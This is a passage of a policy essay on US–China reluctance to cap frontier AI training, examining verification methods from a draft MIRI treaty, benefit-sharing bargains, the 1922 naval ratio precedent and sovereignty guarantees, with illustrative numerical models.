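A government that sees no serious danger has no reason to accept even a small sacrifice, which is enough to explain its refusal. This explains American policy in 2025 well. CSIS links the administration's position to its scepticism about large-scale risks from AI, and quotes Kratsios dismissing existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation".

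That explanation was weaker by late 2026. The administration had seen AI agents break into real systems and had begun to restrict some models itself. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems and releasing them selectively, with few clear rules. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. A government that restricts powerful models at home but rejects international rules for them appears to be guarding its sovereignty.

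The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because these restrictions covered who could use finished models. They suggest that officials worried about misuse or about foreigners getting access, but they don't show that anyone in the White House thought training a more capable model was dangerous in itself, which is the belief that would justify a cap. In November Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that had to be watched, and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, VOA reported. Someone with that view could refuse a cap without thinking much about sovereignty or China.

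Chinese officials have also described AI as dangerous, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that it must stay under human control. But Chen's warning was mostly about what hostile people might do with American models. A government that fears this might want limits on its rival's AI and see no need for any on its own.

Commercial interest could produce the same refusals. A government that wanted to protect its companies' income would oppose a cap even if monitoring were perfect, and might oppose it even if it had no rival, because the companies would still lose sales. The White House has a stake in those sales. CSIS describes a July 2025 executive order that aimed to spread American AI technology and standards around the world. Trump has also consulted Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which generally favours selling some chips to China.

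But the companies want different things. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, and in November Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed the Paris declaration while Google and Meta did not. If the American government were just following its leading AI developers, it should have been more open to a slowdown than it was. A sceptic could answer that executives can safely support a slowdown they do not expect to happen, and that endorsing a voluntary text commits them to little. Nvidia's interest differs from the developers', because a cap on training could reduce demand for its chips.

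### Bargaining, factions and mixed motives

Governments also choose their stated reasons strategically. A government holding out for better terms will exaggerate its objections, and one that doesn't intend to sign will look for a respectable excuse. Claiming that the agreement can't be verified is a good excuse because it blames the other side.

Some invented numbers show how little such a statement can prove. Suppose we think it equally likely that a government fears cheating or doubts the danger. If it fears cheating, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will say publicly that it cannot verify a limit. If it doubts the danger, there is still a 60 per cent chance, because the excuse is useful. Once we hear the statement, the probability that it fears cheating rises only from 50 per cent to

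0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

Suppose the government spends heavily on monitoring technology. If we think a government that fears cheating has a 40 per cent chance of doing this and one that doubts the danger has a 5 per cent chance, the spending alone would raise the probability that the government fears cheating from 50 to about 89 per cent. Conduct is much better evidence than a speech when it would waste money under one of the motives.

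Attributing a single motive to a government can also be misleading. In September, while Sacks said that nobody could verify a Chinese promise, Bessent was preparing talks with Beijing. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. In China, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke of a growing need for cooperation on AI in the same week that the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay. These people may have had different fears, and a change that satisfied one of them might not have moved the others, so what a government would accept depends on which of them prevails.

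Even a single decision-maker can have both objections, and then the four changes may mislead an observer about why it refuses. In the earlier example, the leader would gain 6 from a limit and the follower would gain 10. The leader's sensitivity to the gap is 2 and its sovereignty cost is 9, so it values the limit at −2 before the sovereignty cost and −11 after it. If a transfer equalises the gains at 8 each, the leader's valuation rises to −1 and it still refuses, so an observer would conclude that its objection was about sovereignty. If the negotiators instead remove all outside control but leave the gap in gains, its valuation is −2 and it also refuses, so it seems to fear its rival. The leader would sign only if the negotiators made both changes.

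Smaller objections can mislead in the opposite way. With a sensitivity of 1 and a sovereignty cost of 3, the leader values the original limit at −1. Equalising the gains would raise that to 5, while removing outside control instead would raise it to 2. Either change alone would persuade the leader to sign, so whichever objection the negotiators addressed first would seem to be the real one.

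## Mutual verification: what it cures and what it costs

Mutual verification gives a government that fears cheating a better chance of discovering a violation in time to respond, and gives its rival less reason to attempt one.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will attempt a forbidden training run, and light monitoring would miss 60 per cent of such attempts. The chance of undetected cheating is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. If inspectors would miss only 20 per cent, and the greater risk of being caught halves the chance that the rival tries, the chance of undetected cheating falls to 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 per cent.

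Better monitoring does not reduce the fear that a limit will benefit some states more than others. If a training cap lets a trailing state catch up, inspectors can only confirm that the state is complying with the cap.

### A complete draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a fifteen-article treaty that shows what verification might involve. MIRI is an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extreme danger to humanity. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The researchers accept that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

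The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, so either government could block any decision. A technical body would run the day-to-day monitoring, subject to a veto by either government. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join and propose amendments, but the Council could rewrite the treaty without their votes. Brazil would therefore give up much more sovereignty than China.

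The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 cap in the earlier examples. Developers could train existing models further, using up to 10^23 operations. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission, and smaller ones would not. By mid-2025 developers had already built 50 to 100 models above the new limit, which people could keep using. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

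To enforce these limits, the coalition would track the chips. The draft measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

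Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, list them and move them into declared facilities. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A broken chip would still count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

Monitors would then continuously check what the chips were doing. The treaty allows companies to run existing models, so the monitors' main task would be to distinguish this from training new ones. If they could not, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

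The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the computation needed to train it. This restriction protects the treaty's checks as well as slowing AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s could then train it outside any monitored facility in 27 days instead of two years.

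For the same reason, the draft restricts research into training across many scattered sites and into more efficient AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, as long as that research did not advance general abilities.

### Where the draft intrudes most

A company planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a model far smaller than today's best, and an American official could do the same in China. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, which would give the company's secrets some protection, but the company still could not decide for itself whether to go ahead with the run.

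The checks on research would focus on individual people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors inside organisations that seemed risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work. That is few enough to track, but a government might be less willing to let a rival question its best scientists than to let it count chips. Interviews would also never give as much assurance as counting chips, because a researcher can keep an idea secret.

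States would give up the most sovereignty under the enforcement provisions. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against measured actions of this kind, so a state that signed would accept in advance that others might use force on its territory. Leaving would not restore its freedom, because it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

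The challenge inspections, by contrast, are weaker than they first appear. A member could ask to inspect a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits to each country a year. But approval requires consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. This spares both governments a serious sovereignty cost, but it weakens verification where each has most reason to fear the other.

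The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body collects. Inspectors would still have less access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where the draft relies more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the treaty easier to accept, though they admit some members might find it unfair. The reduced access would also leave some of the weakest checks at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden run.

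### What full compliance would leave uneven

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but its terms look more mixed than that. American companies could keep selling their existing models, and China could not legally train anything comparable. The United States could also use its veto to stop China from buying chip-making machines. But members could normally buy finished chips from one another, which would undo much of the effect of American export controls. Each government would have to judge whether these terms favoured its rival on balance.

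Verification among members also does little about states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American halt, and that someone else might catch up perhaps a couple of years after a joint halt. In its draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes rewards and penalties to address this. Members would get access to monitored chips and help with the cost of monitoring, while outsiders would lose access to chips and be barred from selling AI services in members' markets.

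### From satellites to inspectors

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that most such checks still needed years of research before they could be ready.

National technical means are the least intrusive form of verification. Satellites can detect large data centres, their waste heat and the power lines that supply them. They reveal little to a rival beyond a site's position, size and electricity use. Governments already have these tools. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A state might hide such a load in a plant that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters.

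They rate how well different methods would help a foreign government find clusters of each size:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some use | Little use | Very useful |
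| 100 | 4 months | Little use | Little use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use | Some use |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and satellites could not be relied on to find it. *Mechanisms* is even more pessimistic about searching for hidden data centres, and suggests it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Scher and colleagues expect registration of the smallest clusters to take up to two years, although their treaty allows 120 days.

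Tracking the chips themselves is a better way to find smaller clusters. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. A register of owners and locations would show when chips had gone missing, but it would also reveal how many each owner had bought and where they kept them. *Mechanisms* estimated that governments could set one up in less than a year.

The register would work best for new chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who connected 100,000 of them could break the treaty's limit in under three hours.

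Whistleblowers and interviews might expose a secret project that left no trace in sales records. Governments can already use both and have done so under other agreements. But a person who knows about a violation usually knows much else, so a government might see the draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers and their families as a rival's invitation to its engineers to leave with their knowledge.

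Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply, which shows the farthest away it could be. A rival might learn only the chip's general area. But a chip proves its identity with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

*Mechanisms* expressed doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state and estimated that secure new ones would take at least two years. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on monitoring devices built into chips. In August 2026, Barnett wrote in *The Closing Window* that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

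Auditors could check whether chips were busy without learning what the chips were doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip was working on something else. The test would be most useful for chips that an owner had declared idle, because a chip answering customers' questions would be busy too.

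Another method restricts the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions with text. Inspectors could let each group of 128 chips communicate freely but allow only slow links between groups. The owner could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine the groups for one large training run.

Inspectors would need access to the building to check the connections but would not have to see any code. *Mechanisms* considered the method one of the more promising because it needed only small changes to existing equipment. It would become less reliable if developers learned to train well over slow links, as several companies are trying to do.

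Under the most informative checks, the operator must account for all the time its chips have spent working. The operator records every job, and inspectors repeat some of them to see whether they get the same results. A site with 1,000 H100s provides 24,000 chip-hours a day, and a forbidden run of 10^24 operations needs about 280,000. If the records account for all but 1,000 chip-hours a day, the operator would need more than nine months to complete the run in those unrecorded hours.

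Repeating a computing job to verify it requires the original code and data, which the operator may want to keep secret. The two governments would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them, which *Mechanisms* says would be hard to achieve.

Inspectors can do some useful checks without new technology. They can count chips, install cameras and confirm that a machine is off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But this means governments can, for now, get strong assurance only from the most intrusive checks.

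### How much intrusion is worth accepting

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agreement is worth 8 to a government if its rival keeps it, and that being cheated costs the government 20. The chance of undetected cheating is q, and the sovereignty cost of the monitoring is s. The government's valuation is

8(1 − q) − 20q − s = 8 − 28q − s.

This assumes that detection comes early enough to stop the violation and save the agreement.

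| Monitoring | Chance of undetected cheating (q) | Sovereignty cost (s) | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.3 | 1 | −1.4 |
| Intrusive inspection | 0.05 | 7 | −0.4 |
| Less revealing monitoring | 0.1 | 3 | 2.2 |

The government refuses the first two versions and accepts the third, less revealing monitoring, even though it is twice as likely as intrusive inspection to miss cheating. Switching to intrusive inspection would reduce the expected loss from cheating by 1.4 but add 4 to the sovereignty cost.

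The two refusals have different causes. Light monitoring would fail even with no sovereignty cost, because no agreement is worth having once q is above about 29 per cent. Intrusive inspection fails because of its sovereignty cost, without which it would be worth 6.6. A negotiator would make the agreement less attractive by removing the remaining checks in response to the first refusal, or by adding more in response to the second.

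Intrusive inspection may be worth even less than the table shows because of the transparency–security trade-off. If inspectors also took home secrets, and losing them lowered the government's valuation by 2, that valuation would fall from −0.4 to −2.4. This loss is not part of s because it depends on the rival.

The formula also leaves out uneven gains. Suppose a kept agreement would give the government 8 and its rival 13, and the government's sensitivity to the gap is 2. By Grieco's formula, the agreement is worth 8 − 2 × (13 − 8), or −2, to the government. It would refuse the agreement even if monitoring were perfect and required no loss of sovereignty.

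### Whether the checks would work

David Sacks's claim that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to slow down is true today, when neither country has inspectors in place. It is much less convincing about the verification system the two governments could build. *Mechanisms* concludes that many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice if governments had strong political will and cooperated with the checks. Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once.

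These replies come from a small group. Scher helped write both works, and Barnett co-wrote the draft. Both works also acknowledge serious weaknesses. *Mechanisms* warns that many ways of checking what chips are doing would be hard to secure against a state determined to cheat. The United States and China have announced no joint test in a working data centre, so the evidence consists of engineering arguments and experience with other technologies.

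The technical case will also weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper figure, 16 H100s that need two years to match a model trained with 10^24 operations would need only about 12 days after one year of progress. Inspectors would then have to search for much smaller clusters, which would mean entering many more buildings.

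Checks on training might also come too late. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor its use as well, which would be far more intrusive because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

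Barnett argues that major powers may refuse intrusive checks even if the technology works. They might not want rivals to track chips in military data centres or look into secret research programmes. Even a government with no forbidden project would still have to convince others that its closed buildings don't contain one. If the two sides distrusted every monitoring device, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the income from existing models.

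Barnett counters with the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept comparable checks on AI today but might do so if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. In the earlier example, if such fear raised the value of a kept agreement from 8 to 12, intrusive inspection would be worth 3.4 instead of −0.4, with no change in the sovereignty cost.

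START is good evidence that rivals can accept inspectors, who made hundreds of visits in its first few years. It is weaker evidence that the United States and China could agree on inspections quickly. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and Washington and Moscow signed it in the last months of the Soviet Union, when their rivalry had eased.

Barnett argues that a refusal of inspections can be reversed, but that progress in algorithms almost never can. Governments that refuse inspections could therefore change their minds after the checks have become much harder to carry out. For military sites that stay closed to inspectors, he suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies and records of chip sales as partial substitutes. These work best on large sites and properly recorded chips, so a government worried about a few thousand smuggled chips in a rival's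 military base would have little more than light monitoring to rely on.

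## Shared benefits and balanced limits: what they cure and what they risk

To win over a government that expects to fall behind even if everyone obeys a limit, negotiators would have to change who gains from the limit. They could compensate the state that gains less or set different limits for different states. They could also ask the leading state to promise not to use its advantage against the others.

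### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing means giving other states part of the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the options by what is shared. A state could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and engineers; access to finished systems, by letting foreigners use them over the internet or by releasing them for anyone to download; or the money earned from AI.

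Money is the most flexible benefit to share because the recipient can spend it on anything. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits to pay for foreign aid, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

Some supporters of benefit sharing want to reduce poverty, and others want poorer countries to have more control over the technology they use. Dennis and colleagues also describe a geopolitical motive, which is the most relevant to limiting AI development. If benefits go only to states that join a safety agreement, a state that expects to gain little from the agreement itself has another reason to sign.

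The value of such an offer depends on how much it gives the recipient that it couldn't get otherwise. Dennis and colleagues note that AI may spread through ordinary trade, which would leave the leader with little to offer. Access to American AI would be a real concession to China, though. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded the country from their main services.

Benefits also differ in what the recipient can do with them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. The United States would share a benefit if it let Chinese hospitals use an American medical model over the internet, and it could cut off access at any time. Giving China a full copy of the best American general-purpose model would share power, because China could run the copy on its own chips for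 its own armed forces. Giving China a veto over the training of new American models would also share power. The distinction is blurred, since a large enough payment could change the balance of power by funding the recipient's military.

Shared benefits might satisfy a government that wants income for its companies, but benefits such as better hospitals would not make a government that fears coercion any safer. Justen suspects that China would need a share of power before it gave up its most advanced AI work, because otherwise the United States could keep sole control of the technology and break its promises.

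In the earlier example, a transfer of 2 closed the gap in gains and satisfied both states. But if the leader transfers power, it may develop the same fear it was trying to relieve in the follower.

### Paying a follower in discoveries

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary GovAI draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leading state could discourage a lagging one from racing by sharing some of its discoveries. They model two states that add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the state that makes it a lasting advantage.

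In each round, each state chooses whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. If both know about a discovery, they split its benefit. If only one knows, it keeps the whole benefit.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over an old discovery each time it makes a new one. If the leader has made 12 discoveries and the follower 10, the leader shares its 11th when it makes its 13th, so the gap remains two. If each discovery is worth 0.9 a round, the leader loses 0.45 a round by sharing one, and the follower gains the same amount. In return, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. If either breaks the bargain, the sharing ends and the follower can race again.

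Whether the leader and the follower agree depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, winning the race has a payoff of 1 a round and losing it has a payoff of −4. With a gap of one discovery, the follower refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. With a gap of two, both accept. With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses because it can expect to win without giving anything away.

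If the penalty for losing is only 1, the leader refuses at every gap because it no longer fears a race enough. Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier to reach. But if ordinary AI products are profitable enough, the states reach no bargain at any gap, since each has too much to gain from keeping its own discoveries.

Stafford and Trager also examine what happens if the leader pays the follower money instead of sharing discoveries. The follower then falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery, and may eventually be too far behind for its threat to race again to matter. The leader would stop paying at that point. The follower can foresee this and would start racing just before it happened, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point until no bargain is left. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem by keeping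 the follower close enough to race. In some versions of the model, however, payments work where sharing discoveries does not.

The bargain can hold even if one state cannot check on the other. In one version, the follower can secretly do research while still receiving the leader's discoveries, and only an accident would expose it. The bargain holds if transformative AI is probably many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough, because secret research is then not worthwhile for the follower. Otherwise the follower would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share.

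In another version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to share one discovery every few rounds. This can work too, but an honest leader that has had no recent success may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

These results are less encouraging for limits on AI than they sound. Each version blinds only one of the two states. The follower also has the least reason to cheat when the decisive discovery seems far away, but governments would be most interested in a limit if they thought that discovery was close.

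The model's bargain also restrains only the follower. The leader still builds transformative AI, which in the model is a prize for the winner. If the danger is that nobody could control such a system, the bargain might give the leader more time to be careful, but it would not stop the leader from building it.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise these countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

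The evidence on whether the help worked is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue the bomb. Another found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join the treaty, especially after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began requiring recipients to belong to non-proliferation agreements. Many of the states that gave up the bomb could also rely on a superpower's protection. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such states accept risks that a major power would not, and China has no such protector.

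### Battleships by ratio

Negotiators can also write the balance of power into the limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference mattered to its naval planners, who believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 1.5 times the size of the defending one. At a ratio of 10 to 7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that threshold, but at 10 to 6 it would be 1.67 times the size.

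American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams during the conference, so the American delegation knew that Japan would accept 60 per cent if pressed. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. This made an attack on Japan harder.

Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought the ratio was a good deal. Japan could not afford a naval race with the United States, and the treaty limited the richer country too. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, considered the ratio a humiliation and spent years campaigning against it.

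The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Japan's naval staff protested that the government had overruled it. That November, a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year.

By 1934, Katō Kanji's side controlled naval policy. Japan demanded the same upper limit for every major navy. Britain and the United States refused because, unlike Japan, they had to defend more than one ocean. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

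Rivals could count each other's battleships without inspectors, and the treaty did not end because of verification problems. Some Japanese cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, but Japan left openly and on the treaty's own terms. Japan feared being too weak to defend itself and resented its lower rank, and better monitoring could not have resolved either complaint. The common upper limit it demanded would have satisfied both, so we can't tell from the demand which mattered more.

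The ratio was only one cause. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its army and navy were gaining power over civilian governments. A military government planning to expand might have rejected a 70 per cent ratio too. But the ratio gave opponents of the treaty a grievance that anyone could understand, even though Katō Tomosaburō's calculation proved correct. Once free of the treaty, Japan built battleships of more than 60,000 tons, but in 1940 the US Congress authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the American fleet in a single act.

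### What a ratio for AI would look like

An AI treaty could assign each country a share of the world's AI chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the October 2025 totals at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States and 231,000 in China, or about 10 to 2. A treaty that froze this ratio would leave China far worse placed than Japan was in 1922, when it accepted a ratio of 10 to 6 with the United States in capital ships. To reach 10 to 6, China would have to acquire the equivalent of about 416,000 more H100s, or the United States would have to switch off about 694,000.

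Even the starting point could be disputed. If the count missed a million smuggled H100s, the high end of Scher and colleagues' estimate, China would already be ahead.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that governments could enforce a cap on total data-centre computation by tracking the supply of chips. But a chip's value depends on the software that runs on it. If American training methods were twice as efficient as Chinese ones, a 10-to-6 American lead in chips would become a 20-to-6 lead in results. AI can also help improve those methods, so a state with more chips could use the extra ones to widen its lead.

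A treaty could instead apply the ratio to the largest training run. Suppose it allowed American runs of 10^26 operations and Chinese runs of 6 × 10^25. The Chinese developer would need methods about 1.67 times as efficient to match the American model. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, China would get there in

ln(1.67) / ln(3) ≈ 0.47 years,

or about five and a half months. If methods improved equally fast in both countries, China would stay that far behind, which is a little closer than the seven months that Finke cites. A ratio of about 10 to 5.3 would preserve the seven-month gap.

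Negotiators could therefore design a ratio that roughly preserved the present balance, though they would have to revise it as estimates of progress changed. Beijing might still find it intolerable to sign an agreement that gave China the lower limit. The equal cap of 10^26 in earlier examples, which would let the follower catch up, is the AI equivalent of Japan's common upper limit.

### Promises not to use an advantage

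If a limit left one state ahead, that state could promise the others that they had nothing to fear. Aarne and Petrie discuss how special hardware might make such a promise believable. Each AI chip would have a second processor, in a tamper-proof case, that could prove what the chip was doing or stop it from running forbidden work.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of assurance. A balance-of-power guarantee prevents any state from getting too far ahead, for example through caps on computation, shared access to the best models or a mutual veto over training. A sovereignty guarantee lets one state pull ahead but assures the others that it will not threaten their independence. This second guarantee addresses the fear of what a stronger rival might do, so it has little to do with sovereignty costs in the sense used so far.

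Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading country might promise not to develop technology that could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. The 1972 treaty on missile defences shows that states can restrict a known technology of this kind. But AI might invent others that nobody has thought of, and Aarne and Petrie say checking for these could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. A guarantee might also rely on military AI that refuses to take part in an attack, though they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

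Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees and followers to prefer a balance of power. A follower that accepts a sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep growing. By the time someone invents a weapon that the guarantee does not cover, the follower may be too weak to demand a new guarantee. The follower would do better to bargain early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

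Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look at promises the United States could make alone, mainly to prevent war. A rival that expected the United States to gain overwhelming power through AI might attack first, so Washington might want to show that it would not use such power to threaten the rival's survival.

It is difficult to make the penalty for breaking a public promise large enough to deter a government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 50 in a war now, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rival later. If it would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise not to do so, it would still gain 70 overall. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to remove the gain.

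Spending 30 in advance as a sign of good faith would not help either, because both kinds of government would do it and the rival could not tell them apart. The aggressive government would spend the 30, avoid the war and still come out 70 ahead later. A peaceful one would also spend 30 to avoid a war in which it would lose 50.

A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment seems more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. But AI might make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, or so powerful that it could take them back by force. A more aggressive government might also replace the one that made the commitment. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such an arrangement today.

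They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can produce overwhelming power, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it first and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. The combined risk is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 per cent.

If restraint halves the last probability, the risk falls to 4 per cent. A government that refused a limit whenever the risk exceeded 6 per cent, as the leader did in an earlier example, would now accept. An imperfect promise might therefore be enough to secure its agreement, although the promise would have to last through several changes of president.

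### Faster rivals, broken promises and dependence

Sharing can help a rival catch up. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving a follower AI technology improves its chance of winning a race and may lead it to join one it would otherwise have avoided. Justen adds that states that expect payment for slowing down may speed up first to improve their bargaining position. Followers have a similar incentive to speed up in Stafford and Trager's model, because a leader that refuses to share with a distant follower may be willing to share with a closer one.

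Recipients also have good reason to doubt promises of future benefits. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target. Justen suggests that a wary follower could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the benefits stopped. That would protect the follower, but the leader would then have to worry about how quickly the follower could restart.

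A recipient that does get what it was promised may come to depend on it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier AI must either rely on American or Chinese systems or risk falling behind in wealth and military strength. If they rely on those systems, the supplier can copy their data, raise its prices or cut them off. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the danger of being cut off is real.

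Dependence on a supplier is itself a sovereignty cost, because the recipient loses control over services its economy needs. This cost would remain even if the supplier were a close ally, and more sharing of the same kind would increase it.

The forms of sharing that make a recipient more independent tend to be the ones that help it race:

| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Likely effect on the follower |
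|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future payments | More freedom, and possibly more to spend on its own AI |
| Remote access to a model | Yes, at any time | Useful services but continued dependence |
| A copy of a model | No | Less dependence and a faster AI programme |
| Chips delivered to the follower | Only future deliveries | Less dependence and a faster AI programme |
| A veto over new training | Only by breaking the agreement | More influence without more technology of its own |

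Special hardware might reduce this conflict. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to put a model on another state's chips. The model's owner could not withdraw it, and the recipient could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The recipient would still depend on the owner for the next model. Patell and Guest note that the hardware could take several more years to develop.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized countries build frontier AI together, which would make them less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. It would also create another frontier developer, and no limit would work unless the countries in the project signed it.

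### A leader that expects to win

All these remedies require concessions from the leader, and a leader that feels sure of winning may see no reason to make them. McGuire expects a wider American lead to make Beijing more willing to accept limits. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower with little hope of winning has more reason to accept a bargain, which suggests he could be right. But a wider lead could also make Washington less willing to offer one. The United States might then get China to agree to limit its AI without accepting a limit itself.

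In the model, a leader far ahead will still share if it is afraid enough of accidents the follower's research could cause. A government would have a similar reason to bargain, however large its lead, if it believed a careless rival could lose control of its AI, but Trump has shown little sign of that fear.

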